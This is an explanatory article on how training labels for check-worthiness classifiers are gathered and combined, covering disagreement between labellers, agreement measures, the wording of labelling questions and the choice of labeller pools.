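# Who should label training data for subjective judgements such as check-worthiness, and what averaging their answers does to the model

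## Check-worthiness and why people disagree about it

Check-worthiness is how much a claim deserves a fact-check, given that fact-checkers can examine only some of the claims they meet. A claim here is a statement about the world that someone could in principle check. Since the mid-2010s, researchers and fact-checking organisations have built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to estimate check-worthiness. Many of these programs learn from sentences that people have marked as worth checking or not, and those people often disagree. The builder of a classifier has to decide what to ask them, whom to ask, how many to ask, and how to combine conflicting answers into the one value the program learns to reproduce. Each decision changes what the program predicts. The same problem arises with other subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic.

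### Why fact-checkers have to choose

Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, says its staff can examine only a tiny fraction of what they see because, on an ordinary day, British politicians give dozens of interviews, newspapers and websites publish thousands of articles, and social media users post many millions of messages. The monitoring software that Full Fact shares with more than 40 organisations processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. A single check takes around a day, according to Kartal, Kutlu and Guvenen (2020), in *Too Many Claims to Fact-Check*. Even if only one sentence in a thousand merited a check, each weekday would create more than 300 days of work. The number of fact-checking projects has also fallen. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects worldwide in June 2026, after a year in which more than 30 stopped and 10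 started.

Fact-checkers therefore have to choose which claims to check. Full Fact's staff consider how prominent the speaker is, how often people repeat the claim, how much harm it might do, how wrong it is and whether they could get it corrected, among other things. The charity calls this process "not an exact science".

*Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) describes four tasks in sequence: monitoring the media, detecting claims, checking them and publishing the results. Choosing which claims to check falls between detecting and checking, and a classifier can help with that choice in a modest or an ambitious way. Full Fact's classifier took the modest approach, putting probable claims in bold in a live transcript and leaving the fact-checkers to decide which mattered. In four live sessions, it caught every claim that the fact-checkers highlighted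 by hand. It also caught many that they ignored, which the team expected because the fact-checkers were choosing by their knowledge of the subject and the week's news. Some fact-checkers began skimming transcripts outside their own field, which they had never had time to read in full.

A check-worthiness classifier also automates part of the choice of what to fact-check. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab* (Atanasova, Màrquez and colleagues, 2018) describes a research competition in which entrants had to rank all the sentences of a political debate by their priority for fact-checking. If a fact-checker works down such a list from the top until the day runs out, the program's ranking determines which sentences go unread.

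### Labels, targets and scores

The classifier learns from examples that each pair a sentence with a training target. The target is the value the classifier should output for that sentence. To obtain targets, the builder shows each sentence to several labellers, who each give it a label, such as yes or no to whether it is worth checking.

Suppose five labellers read a sentence and three say yes, it is check-worthy. The builder can keep only the majority's answer and set the target to yes, or 1. This single category is called a hard label. Alternatively, the builder can keep the share who said yes, 3/5 = 0.6, which is called a soft label. A unanimous yes would produce the same hard label as this 3–2 split, so only the soft label shows that the labellers disagreed. Even the soft label doesn't record who the two dissenters were or why they dissented.

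During training, the program compares its output with the target, adjusts its internal parameters to narrow the gap, and repeats this over thousands of examples. It can then give an unlabelled sentence a score, usually between 0 and 1. People then decide whether to rank sentences by score or set a cut-off above which a sentence goes to a fact-checker. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues note that ranking suits live broadcasts poorly, since nobody knows which sentences will rank highest until the broadcast ends.

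### Factual is one thing, important another

ClaimBuster, from the University of Texas at Arlington, was the first system built for check-worthiness. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes its training data, 23,533 sentences that candidates spoke in US presidential debates between 1960 and 2016. Labellers put each sentence into one of three categories. Non-factual sentences, which include opinions, promises and many questions, contain no factual claim. Unimportant factual sentences contain a factual claim, but the general public would not care whether it is true. Check-worthy factual sentences contain a claim that the public would want to know is true or false.

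Three sentences from the dataset show why the scheme needs more than a yes or no. "We need to cut the business tax rate in America" concerns something voters care about but contains nothing to check. "I am a son of a Methodist minister" is easy to check, but hardly anyone needs to know whether it is true. "When they tried to reduce taxes, he voted against that 127 times" can be checked and could change someone's vote. A labeller can decide whether a sentence is factual mostly by reading it, but to decide whether it is important, they have to imagine a public and guess what those people want to know.

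A claim can also be false without being important. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 pieces of content that Full Fact had already checked. All were false in some way, and AI had or might have helped to make them. The researchers judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. In 19 cases the topic was trivial, and in 24 too few people had believed the claim for it to matter.

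The people who separated important from unimportant sentences for ClaimBuster were mostly students. The team paid 405 participants, 370 of them students, and trained each on 40 sentences with explanations. About one in ten of the sentences they then saw was a hidden test that three experts had labelled beforehand. The team relied on the 101 people whose answers matched the experts' closely enough (86 students, 5 professors, 4 journalists and 6 others) and used their majority label as the target.

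The matching rule was lenient about importance. Participants gained 0.2 points for a match, lost 2.5 for mistaking a non-factual sentence for a check-worthy one (or the reverse), and lost 0.7 for any other mistake. They qualified if their total was not negative, so someone could confuse important with unimportant facts on about 22 per cent of the tests and still qualify, but could confuse non-factual with check-worthy sentences on only about 7 per cent. Even the qualified participants gave a wrong answer on 5 per cent of the tests, most often by marking an unimportant fact as check-worthy. Answers counted as wrong if they differed from those of three experts, so some of these mistakes may have been differences of opinion.

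Fact-checking organisations do not share one standard for choosing what to check. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020) compares how they say they select claims. Snopes follows its readers' interests and claims to avoid judging importance. PolitiFact looks for significant statements that might mislead, while FactCheck.org considers suspected falsity and the election calendar. The paper also cites a dataset that records which sentences nine outlets chose to check from the 2016 US debates. Only one of the 880 sentences was chosen by all nine. That figure exaggerates the disagreement, because an outlet that passed over a sentence did not necessarily think it unworthy of checking. The outlet may have lacked the time, or it may have asked the speaker for evidence, found it sufficient and published nothing, as happens at FactCheck.org.

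### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report agreement between labellers as Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and labels that match no better than random ones give 0.

If two labellers judge five claims, and both say yes to two, both say no to two and they split on the fifth, their observed disagreement is 1/5, or 0.2. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all ten, five yes and five no, would differ. That is (2 × 5 × 5) ÷ (10 × 9), or 0.56. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.56 = 0.64.

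If both instead say no to four claims and split on the fifth, they still agree on 80 per cent of the claims. But the ten labels now include one yes and nine noes, so the chance of drawing two different labels is (2 × 1 × 9) ÷ (10 × 9) = 0.2, and alpha drops to 0. This is a practical worry because check-worthy sentences are a small minority in most political speech. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a study of climate disinformation, adds a separate measure of agreement on positive cases because alpha can look misleadingly low for rare labels.

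Four datasets give an idea of the values that occur. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues had 80 volunteers from Full Fact's newsletter sort sentences from political television into seven categories, including quantities, predictions, personal experience and "not a claim". They deliberately left out importance, which they considered an editorial judgement for fact-checkers. *MM-Claims* (Cheema, Hakimov and colleagues, 2022) collected labels for tweets with images from three labellers per tweet. *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026) applied ClaimBuster's categories to 1,615 claims from a white supremacist forum to create the WSF-ARG+ dataset. *WorthIt* (Daffara, Ramponi and Tonelli, 2025) labelled 2,160 widely shared Italian posts on migration, climate change and public health.

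| Study | Labellers | What they had to tell apart | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konstantinovskiy and colleagues | 80 volunteers | seven categories | 0.46 |
| | | the same, merged into claim or not | 0.53 |
| | | the same, merged into quantity or not | 0.70 |
| Cheema and colleagues | graduate students | claim or not | 0.53 |
| | | no claim, unimportant claim, check-worthy claim | 0.39 |
| | researchers | claim or not | 0.57 |
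| | | no claim, unimportant claim, check-worthy claim | 0.47 |
| Ocampo and colleagues | three experts | ClaimBuster's three categories | 0.54 |
| | | check-worthy or not | 0.57 |
| Daffara and colleagues | two experts | factual and verifiable, or not | 0.83 |
| | | check-worthiness on a five-point scale | 0.69 |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the datasets. The two-way figure for MM-Claims concerns whether a tweet contains a claim, while the one for WSF-ARG+ concerns whether a claim is worth checking. The datasets also differ in their texts, their labellers and how often each category occurs. Daffara and colleagues' two labellers also met after each round to correct slips, which raises alpha.

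A definition that raises alpha can also exclude claims that fact-checkers want to find. Full Fact's alpha reached 0.70 only when the team restricted claims to statements of quantity and dropped predictions and personal experience from the calculation. To avoid missing claims, the fact-checkers preferred the broader definition, which had an alpha of 0.53.

Comparisons within one dataset are safer, and *WorthIt* offers the cleanest because the same two people judged the same posts. They labelled almost the same number of posts as factual (1,413 and 1,432), but one rated 1,011 posts as probably or definitely check-worthy and the other only 784. Both gave that rating to 739 posts, which were almost all of the stricter labeller's choices. Of the 317 posts that only one of them rated check-worthy, 272 were chosen by the more generous labeller. The two seem to have had similar ideas of which posts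 mattered more, but different ideas of how much a post must matter to deserve a check.

In WSF-ARG+, all three experts agreed on 52 per cent of the claims and chose three different categories on 4.5 per cent. They split two to one on another 43 per cent, so a majority vote overrules one expert on those claims.

### Why labellers differ

Alpha measures how much people disagree but not why. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on labeller disagreement, cites work by Sandri and colleagues that traced disagreements over offensive language to sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, with subjectivity the most common cause. Labellers disagree about check-worthiness for much the same reasons: carelessness, an ambiguous claim or instruction, unequal knowledge, and different values or interests.

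Carelessness covers misreadings, fatigue and clicking through for the money. Xu and Jurgens report that labellers were inconsistent in about 25 per cent of their answers across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency may not be carelessness, since a person who finds a claim borderline may honestly label it differently on different days. Training, hidden test sentences and a second look can remove much of the carelessness.

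Clearer rules resolve some of the ambiguity, but not all of it. When one of Full Fact's volunteers asked how to treat a rhetorical question about why Brussels officials should regulate the sale of bananas, the team ruled that a question counts as whatever claim it contains, which settles every similar case. Sometimes labellers need context instead, and ClaimBuster's labellers could open the four preceding sentences, which they did about 14 per cent of the time. Full Fact's team also tried a category for trivial claims but abandoned it, because "The NHS is there for everyone" could strike one reader as a platitude and another as a statement of law. Even with the final guidance, volunteers still disagreed most over whether a sentence was an "other type of claim" or "not a claim".

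Labellers' knowledge affects their answers because a claim's importance often depends on facts outside the sentence. Full Fact has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on NHS waiting lists with the number of cases. A labeller who knows this will be alert to a possible error in a new figure for patients waiting, while another sees an ordinary statistic. Cheema and colleagues state that the answer depends on the labeller's background and knowledge. Briefing notes and training in the subject can narrow this gap, at least for facts that somebody can write down in advance.

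People can disagree about check-worthiness even when they understand a claim the same way, because their interests or values differ. Kartal and colleagues give the example of two claims about migration, one about Mexican immigrants to the United States and one about refugees crossing the Mediterranean. Americans might find only the first worth checking, and Europeans only the second. Two careful people with the same facts can also disagree about whether a claim that seriously harms a small group matters more than a minor falsehood that millions will hear.

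Rules can make people with different views of the public's interests give the same answer, but only by deciding the matter for them. When the ClaimBuster team selected participants by how well they matched three experts, agreement rose partly because the selection was more likely to exclude people with a different view of those interests. The harm model in *Fact checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) is a more open attempt. It has fact-checkers ask whether a claim leaves a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to cause a given harm, and whether the believers have the means and motive to act. These questions rely on evidence, so they should reduce disagreement caused by vagueness or ignorance. But somebody still has to decide which injuries count as harm and how to rank them, and Cunliffe-Jones concedes that consistency between individuals and between organisations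 remains a challenge.

A soft label of 0.6 doesn't show why the labellers disagreed. If three of five people said a claim was worth checking, the other two may have been tired, read the sentence differently, not known that the claim was spreading, or belonged to a group with no stake in it. Asking fifty more people helps if the cause is tiredness, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If people disagree because they care about different things, fifty more answers only measure the split more precisely. Telling these two situations apart takes statistical methods that need many answers from each labeller.

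## Deciding what question to ask the labellers

A builder can settle much of what disagreement between labellers will mean by deciding, before labelling starts, whether they should follow a rule or give their own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. In prescriptive labelling, everyone applies one written rule, whatever their own view. In descriptive labelling, each person gives their own view, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. A social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people's ideas of hatefulness vary needs descriptive ones. If the builder doesn't choose, the labels neither record the range of opinion nor apply any one rule consistently.

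### What a disagreement means

When labellers disagree on a prescriptive question, either somebody misapplied the rule or the rule was unclear. The remedy is adjudication, in which someone with authority over the rule rereads the item, settles the label and rewrites the rule if it was unclear. Averaging the answers would build the mistakes into the target. Suppose a claim is plainly check-worthy under the rule, but each labeller has a one-in-five chance of misapplying it. The average of many answers will approach 0.8, although the correct target is 1.

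A descriptive question has no correct answer for an adjudicator to find. If 60 per cent of the labeller pool want a claim checked, the average answer from a random sample of the pool will approach 0.6 as the sample grows, which is what the builder wanted to know. An adjudicator would replace that figure with a single opinion. Röttger and colleagues object to collapsing descriptive answers into one category because minority views disappear, but they list training on the full distribution of answers as a benefit of descriptive labelling. The weakness of the method is that a careless answer looks just like a sincere one, since there is no rule to test it against.

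The same team ran an experiment to show how much the instructions matter. They divided 60 people at random into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They chose only tweets on which the labellers of an older dataset had split two to one. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a one-sentence definition.

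Agreement averaged 94 per cent in the group with detailed guidelines and 74 per cent in the group giving personal opinions. Their scores on Fleiss' kappa, which has the same reference points as alpha, were 0.78 and 0.20. The control group agreed no more than the opinion group, at 73 per cent and 0.15, and disagreed about much the same posts. People given a short definition under an official-sounding question apparently still answered from their own opinions.

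That should worry anyone who plans to define check-worthiness in one sentence, though the experiment covered only hate speech. It also showed only that people can follow detailed guidelines, not that the guidelines define the category correctly. Detailed guidelines take a lot of work to write, and they can't foresee every case. Facebook's guidelines for its moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers record which guideline they applied to each item, information that most projects lose. An adjudicator could then see whether two labellers who disagreed had read the same rule differently or relied on different rules.

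### Wordings that researchers have used

The ClaimBuster team asked labellers whether the public would want to know if a sentence is true. This question fits neither approach well, because it asks labellers to predict other people's opinions. Suppose 60 per cent of the public would want to know, and every labeller knows this. They would all answer yes, since most of the public is interested, and the soft label would be 1 instead of 0.6. The average of such answers measures how confident labellers are about the majority's view, which can be very different from the share of people who care.

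Konstantinovskiy and colleagues avoided the problem at Full Fact by asking labellers what type of claim a sentence contained and leaving fact-checkers to judge the claim's importance. They expected labellers to think harder when choosing a type than when answering yes or no, and to rely less on personal judgement. They also noted that importance changes with events, as it did for claims about the European Union after the 2016 referendum. A label that records importance can therefore go out of date.

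When the team converted the answers to yes or no, they still had to decide which types counted as claims. They left out "other type of claim", which included voting records, quotations and opinion polls, partly because Full Fact rarely wrote about such claims. This editorial judgement brought importance back into the target after the labellers had finished.

Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse, but Divisive*, kept several judgements apart in their TopicMisinfo dataset. American crowd workers rated 160 claims from 1 to 6 on four questions:

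- whether, in their opinion, fact-checkers should prioritise the claim;
- how far it would interest the general public;
- how likely it was to harm some demographic groups more than others;
- how false it appeared.

The first question is descriptive, while the second requires another prediction about the public. Someone who answers only the first has to weigh interest, harm and falsity privately, and two people can give the same rating for opposite reasons. Separate ratings let the builder see those reasons and choose the weights openly. The researchers expected group harm to divide people most, and used it to compare men's and women's ratings. The dataset can't show how often ordinary speech deserves a check, because its claims all came from published fact-checks, apart from 26 obvious statements, such as "A circle is round", included to test attention.

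*Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020) used seven questions to label tweets in a pilot dataset. The first was whether the tweet contained a verifiable factual claim. If it did, labellers said whether it appeared to contain false information, whether it would interest or affect the public, whether it could harm society, a person, a company or a product, and whether a professional fact-checker should verify it. For every tweet, with or without a factual claim, they also said whether it was harmful to society specifically and whether a government body should pay attention to it.

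Labellers answered several questions about the same tweets, so the dataset shows how much the wording alone can change the share of positive answers. The table gives these shares for the 305 English tweets that contained a factual claim, along with shares calculated from Full Fact's category counts.

| Material | What counts as a positive | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, 4,080 sentences | quantities only | 10% |
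| | quantities, causes, laws and predictions | 19% |
| | all of these and other types of claim | 42% |
| Alam and colleagues, 305 tweets | appears to contain false information | 12% |
| | could harm society, a person, a company or a product | 41% |
| | would interest or affect the public | 79% |
| | worth checking, by a professional or anyone else | 73% |
| | a professional should check it | 52% |
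| | a professional should check it very urgently | 14% |

The last three rows come from a single question. Labellers could answer that a tweet deserved a check but was easy enough for a non-expert to check, and Alam and colleagues counted that answer as a no. If the question had been whether the tweet was worth checking at all, that answer would have counted as a yes, and the share of yeses would have risen from 52 to 73 per cent. Asking whether a tweet appears false gives a very different result. Labellers wanted a professional to check 160 tweets but thought only 37 appeared false, so at least 123 of the 160 did not appear false to them.

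The wording also affected agreement. Kappa was over 0.9 for whether a tweet contained a factual claim, and between about 0.4 and 0.5 for most of the more subjective questions. The exception was whether a professional should check the tweet, which reached 0.8 even though the researchers classed it as subjective. This may be because labellers had just considered falsity, interest and harm, and were instructed to base their answer on those three. The evidence for this is weak, since only two to five people labelled each batch and they revised the guidelines as they went.

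The labellers then met to resolve their disagreements, and the whole research team discussed any that remained. This procedure suits a question that a rule can settle, but works less well for a question about how a tweet appears to the reader, because the meeting turns several honest impressions into one.

*MultiCW* (Hyben, Kula and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 123,722 texts in 16 languages, describes check-worthiness as a continuum but adopts a yes-or-no definition for consistency. A claim is check-worthy if it meets at least one of four criteria: it matters for policy, health, safety or society; people dispute it; it could change opinions or behaviour; or it comes from an influential source. A claim is generally not check-worthy if it is subjective, trivial or common knowledge, or has little effect. The two lists can conflict. The paper's example of a trivial claim is "It rained in Paris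 yesterday", but if a president said it, it would also come from an influential source. The definition does not rank the criteria, so two labellers could apply it faithfully and still disagree.

Most of the dataset's labels did not come from people applying these criteria, because the team combined earlier datasets whose labellers had answered other questions. Among the formally written texts, the team counted material from fact-checking articles as check-worthy "by definition" and sentences from Wikipedia as not check-worthy, because they considered Wikipedia common knowledge. A classifier might therefore do well on this half by recognising an encyclopaedia's style. The team also balanced the two classes, so the even split does not show how common check-worthy claims are.

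### When the label records what fact-checkers did

Some datasets count a sentence as check-worthy if a fact-checking organisation published a check of it, instead of asking labellers. This is cheap, and the labels reflect real professional decisions, but those decisions also depended on staff time, the news that week and what other claims were available. As the previous section explained, FactCheck.org may also look into a claim, receive good evidence from the speaker and publish nothing. The lack of a published check therefore doesn't show that fact-checkers thought a claim wasn't worth checking.

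The share of positives in such a dataset depends heavily on whose work the builder collects. Allein and Moens report that the data for the 2018 CheckThat! competition, which relied on FactCheck.org alone, had 282 positives among 8,946 sentences, or 3 per cent. TATHYA, another collection of US political speech, counted a sentence as positive if any of eight outlets had checked it, and 6 per cent of its sentences qualified. In an edition of ClaimBuster's debate data, whose labellers judged every sentence, the figure was 24 per cent. Part of the gap comes from differences in the speeches the datasets cover, rather than from wording or method.

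Published checks also miss repetitions. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues point out that a claim in an annotated debate transcript may be marked once but not when the speaker repeats it. The training data then contains nearly the same words labelled yes in one place and no in another, and researchers had to relabel one such dataset for this reason.

Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, tried to correct for missing positives. In positive-unlabelled learning, a marked sentence counts as a positive, but an unmarked one counts as unknown. The method first trains a classifier to predict whether a sentence carries a mark. Call its score f, and let c be the share of all positive sentences that somebody marked. If every positive sentence had the same chance of being marked, then

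probability that a sentence is positive = f ÷ c

The builder can estimate c by averaging f over sentences already known to be positive. Suppose the average is 0.4. A sentence with a score of 0.2 then has a 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 chance of being positive. If nobody marked it, the chance is somewhat lower, because the missing mark is itself weak evidence:

w = (1 − c)/c × f/(1 − f) = (0.6/0.4) × (0.2/0.8) = 0.375

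A second classifier then trains on two copies of the sentence, one labelled positive with a weight of 0.375 and the other negative with a weight of 0.625. Wright and Augenstein added a step that turns the unmarked sentences with the highest weights into full positives until the share of positives matches the method's estimate.

They tested both versions on three kinds of text, running each model 15 times and averaging its F1 score, which combines missed positives and false alarms into one figure out of 100. On Wikipedia sentences that needed a citation, the average rose from 81.0 to 81.4 with the basic method and 81.8 with the extra step. That gain is smaller than the typical variation between runs. On Twitter rumours, both versions raised the average from 65.0 to 66.6, and the basic method reached 67.2 when the model had first trained on Wikipedia in the same way.

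The method did worse than ordinary training on political speeches. Ordinary training had a mean average precision of 33.0, compared with 18.8 for the basic method and 26.7 for the version with the extra step. Mean average precision is higher when the marked sentences rank near the top.

To find out why, Wright and Augenstein had two experts relabel the 100 highest-ranked statements of each kind according to whether they made a checkable assertion about the world. Only about a third of the political statements that the experts accepted had a positive label in the original data, compared with 83 per cent for Wikipedia and 87 per cent for Twitter. In one document, a sentence about unemployment claims being near their lowest in almost half a century had a positive label, while one about the unemployment rate being the lowest in decades did not.

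The researchers suggest that the outlets may have been interested only in certain kinds of claim, such as those most likely to be false. If so, the outlets did not mark a random sample of the checkable claims, and no single value of c can correct the scores. A dull but checkable statistic, for example, might have almost no chance of a published check, while a suspicious one has a high chance. The test may also have exaggerated the failure, because it used the same incomplete labels. A model was penalised for ranking a good claim highly if no outlet had checked it.

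A more basic problem is that Wright and Augenstein defined check-worthy as checkable, so they tried to recover every claim that someone could check, while the fact-checkers had chosen only the few they thought deserved checking. The same confusion explains how a Wikipedia sentence can be a positive example in one dataset and a negative one in another. Wright and Augenstein treated sentences with citations as claims that needed evidence, whereas Hyben and colleagues treated Wikipedia sentences as facts that nobody needed to check.

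### Yes or no, or a scale

A graded scale lets the builder decide afterwards how strong a judgement has to be to count as a yes. In Alam and colleagues' data, 79 per cent of the factual tweets were probably or definitely of public interest, but only 20 per cent were definitely so. The builder could not recover that distinction from yes-or-no answers. But labellers may use the points of a scale differently, as the two people who labelled *WorthIt* did, and finer categories leave fewer examples of each. One language model scored 84 out of 100 at predicting whether a tweet was harmful, but 42 at predicting the exact answer on a five-point scale.

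Averaged ratings also mean something different from a share of yes answers. If everyone gives a claim 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, the average converts to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though nobody disagrees. A soft label of 0.6 from yes-or-no answers means four people in ten said no. A builder who wants the model's score to match the share of people who would say yes should ask labellers for a yes or no.

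### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a local newspaper wants labels for claims about the town, and its first draft of the question is "Is this claim worth fact-checking?" Labellers can't tell whose interests count or how scarce the checks are. A prescriptive version could read:

> Answer yes if public evidence could settle the claim and a resident who wrongly believed it might lose money, miss medical treatment or vote differently. Otherwise answer no and state which condition the claim fails. Ignore whether the claim interests you or seems false.

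A descriptive version could read:

> Suppose the newspaper can check one in ten of the claims you will read today. Would you personally want it to check this one? Give your own view, even if you think other residents would disagree.

Suppose five people read the claim that the council will close the swimming pool for a week in March, and three say yes. Under the prescriptive version, an editor finds that the two who said no thought nobody would lose money, while the other three were thinking of members who had paid for that week. The rule leaves open whether such small losses count, so the editor adds a minimum of £50, changes the label to no despite the majority, and rechecks earlier claims that the new limit might affect.

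Under the descriptive version, the same split gives a target of 0.6, and the editor has nothing to correct, since the two who said no may not swim. But if the newspaper wants the figure to represent the town, it will need to ask many more than five people, all of them residents.

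## Choosing who the labellers are

The town newspaper knows whose opinion it wants. Other model builders have to choose between professional fact-checkers, trained students or researchers, paid crowd workers, samples of the public, people affected by the claim, people who know its subject, and volunteers on social media. The choice changes what the model is trained to predict, even if everybody answers carefully, because the average answer only estimates what share of the chosen group would say yes.

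Suppose a claim spreads in the town that immigrants now need a passport to see a doctor. Immigrants make up 10 per cent of residents, and 80 per cent of them want the newspaper to check it, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. A representative pool, drawn at random from all residents, would give a soft label of about

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26

A stratified pool, with equal numbers of immigrants and other residents, would give

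0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

A pool made up only of immigrants would give 0.8. Collecting more labels wouldn't close the gap between these figures, so the newspaper has to decide whose wishes its checks should serve.

### Professional fact-checkers

When professional fact-checkers label a claim check-worthy, they mean roughly that an organisation like theirs should spend time on it. They know which claims public evidence can settle, which ones keep coming back and which ones colleagues have already checked. Most other labellers would have to guess at all this, which is the argument for letting professionals decide.

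Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe how Full Fact currently chooses claims to check, citing a 2025 article by Cunliffe-Jones and Andrew Dudfield for Poynter, an American journalism institute. Full Fact looks for claims on matters under public debate, typically from major politicians and media outlets, and for claims that could damage people's lives or reach a large audience. It also picks some claims because they make good case studies of how misinformation works, and others because Facebook or Instagram users flagged them and they qualify for Meta's fact-checking programme. Full Fact says it also considers whether readers have asked about a claim, whether its audience would want to read the result and whether its checks cover the whole political spectrum. If it had to choose, it would usually check an error by the Prime Minister on national radio before one by a councillor on local radio.

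Several of these criteria describe Full Fact's circumstances more than the claim, and the same is true at other fact-checking organisations. Allein and Moens report that PolitiFact tries to balance its coverage of Democrats and Republicans while concentrating on the party in power. In the 2016 debate data they cite, seven of the nine outlets agreed on only 12 of the 880 sentences, and four agreed on 97. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, a 2024 study of tools for fact-checkers, calls the judgement "multi-faceted, subjective, and even personal".

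The argument from expertise is therefore limited. Knowing how to check a claim about hospital waiting lists doesn't give anyone special authority to decide that it matters more than a claim about school meals. This objection is much weaker if the classifier is for one organisation's newsroom, because the classifier should learn that organisation's audience and mission. Builders typically go wrong when they pool labels from several organisations, or take one organisation's labels, and present the result as check-worthiness in general.

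A global pool of professional fact-checkers would give some populations far more say than others. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2022), in *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems*, counted about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 19 per billion in Asia.

Professional fact-checkers are also the scarcest labellers, and labelling takes time away from their checking. According to Ryan, the number of active fact-checking projects peaked at 464 in 2024 and has fallen since. In Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 45 per cent of organisations said their revenue fell in 2025, and only 23 per cent called their finances sustainable.

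### Students, researchers and crowd workers

Trained students and researchers cost less, and a builder can test them, correct them and bring them together to discuss hard cases. They suit a prescriptive question, where their labels measure how a careful reader applies the rule. They are less suitable for a question about importance, because they tend to be similar in age, education and interests, and their agreement can look like proof that the answer is right.

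They may also judge old material by current interests. Allein and Moens mention that when the ClaimBuster team first collected labels, labellers marked recent presidential candidates' claims as check-worthy more often than those of earlier candidates. Recent candidates may have made more important claims, but it seems at least as likely that labellers cared less about the controversies of past elections.

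Paid crowd workers are people who do small online tasks through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. They are quick to recruit and fairly cheap. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) used them to match 5,322 tweets with professional fact-checks of the same claim. Three workers labelled each tweet, and they were paid about $12.41 an hour. The researchers found the right match themselves for 75 tweets. The workers got 63 of these right, and software that picked the most similar text got 59.

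The researchers could measure the workers' mistakes because each tweet had a right answer, which a question about personal opinion lacks. Even sincere opinions represent only the people who use that marketplace and accepted that task, and hiring a thousand of them doesn't make them a representative sample of the public.

### Proportional say and equal say

People often ask for a diverse pool of labellers without saying what would make it diverse. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) takes three concepts of diversity from the philosophy of science. A group is diverse in the egalitarian sense if its subgroups are the same size, and in the representative sense if its make-up matches that of a chosen population. In the normic sense, a group is more diverse the further it departs from the dominant group, or the closer it comes to an ideal mix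 that may favour people whom society has excluded.

Their example, adapted to labellers, shows how these concepts conflict. The largest ethnic group makes up 40 per cent of the population and three others make up 20 per cent each. Two panels each have ten labellers, including two from the second group and two from the third. The other six come from the largest group in Panel A and from the fourth group in Panel B.

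A common egalitarian measure, Blau's index, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. Both panels score

1 − (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.56

compared with 0.75 for a panel with equal shares. The index ignores which group is which. For the representative concept, Panel A comes closer to the population, because replacing two of its ten members would make it match, while Panel B would need four replacements. (The paper names the other panel here, apparently by a slip.) But if the largest group has long held power and the fourth has long been shut out, Panel B is the more diverse in the normic sense.

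A representative pool rests on the democratic idea that each person's opinion should count equally. Its label estimates the share of a population that wants a claim checked, which is easy to explain and defend in public. The builder still has to choose the population, and a local newspaper could reasonably pick the town's residents, the town's voters or its own readers. Recruiting a random sample is also expensive, and people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

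Even if the pool of labellers is representative, the few who label a given claim may include nobody from a small group. If five randomly chosen residents label each claim and immigrants are 10 per cent of the town, the chance that no immigrant labels a given claim is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. A large enough sample makes this unlikely, but a permanent minority can still lose the vote on every claim that matters mainly to its members.

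Neumann and colleagues make this objection in their paper on justice. They argue that if definitions of check-worthiness refer to the "general public" or to what the greatest number of readers ask about, misinformation aimed at an immigrant community will not count as check-worthy unless it also affects other groups. This is slightly overstated, since people can want a claim checked for their neighbours' sake, as a fifth of the other residents did in the passport example. But a group with no labellers of its own cannot rely on such sympathy, especially when most people have never heard of the problem.

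A stratified pool gives each group the same say. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give two reasons for this balance. The ethical reason is equal participation, and the practical one is that people's circumstances affect what they know and which possibilities they consider. However, the builder must find many labellers from small groups, who may be hard to reach and may end up labelling far more than their share.

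The main weakness of equal say is that the answer depends on how the builder draws the groups. Suppose the newspaper divides the non-immigrants into people born in the town and people who moved there from elsewhere in the country, and 20 per cent of each want the passport claim checked. With three equal groups, the soft label becomes

(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8) ÷ 3 = 0.4

It was 0.5 with two groups, and no labeller has changed their answer. A builder who uses a stratified pool should therefore fix the groups before seeing any labels and publish the reasons for choosing them.

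Recruiting equal numbers from each group can also give weight to poorly supported opinions. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that when the evidence on an issue is strong, a balanced panel of experts may over-represent unfounded outlier views. The same could happen if a builder stratified labellers by their opinion of vaccines, since some would say a vaccine rumour needs no check because they already believe it.

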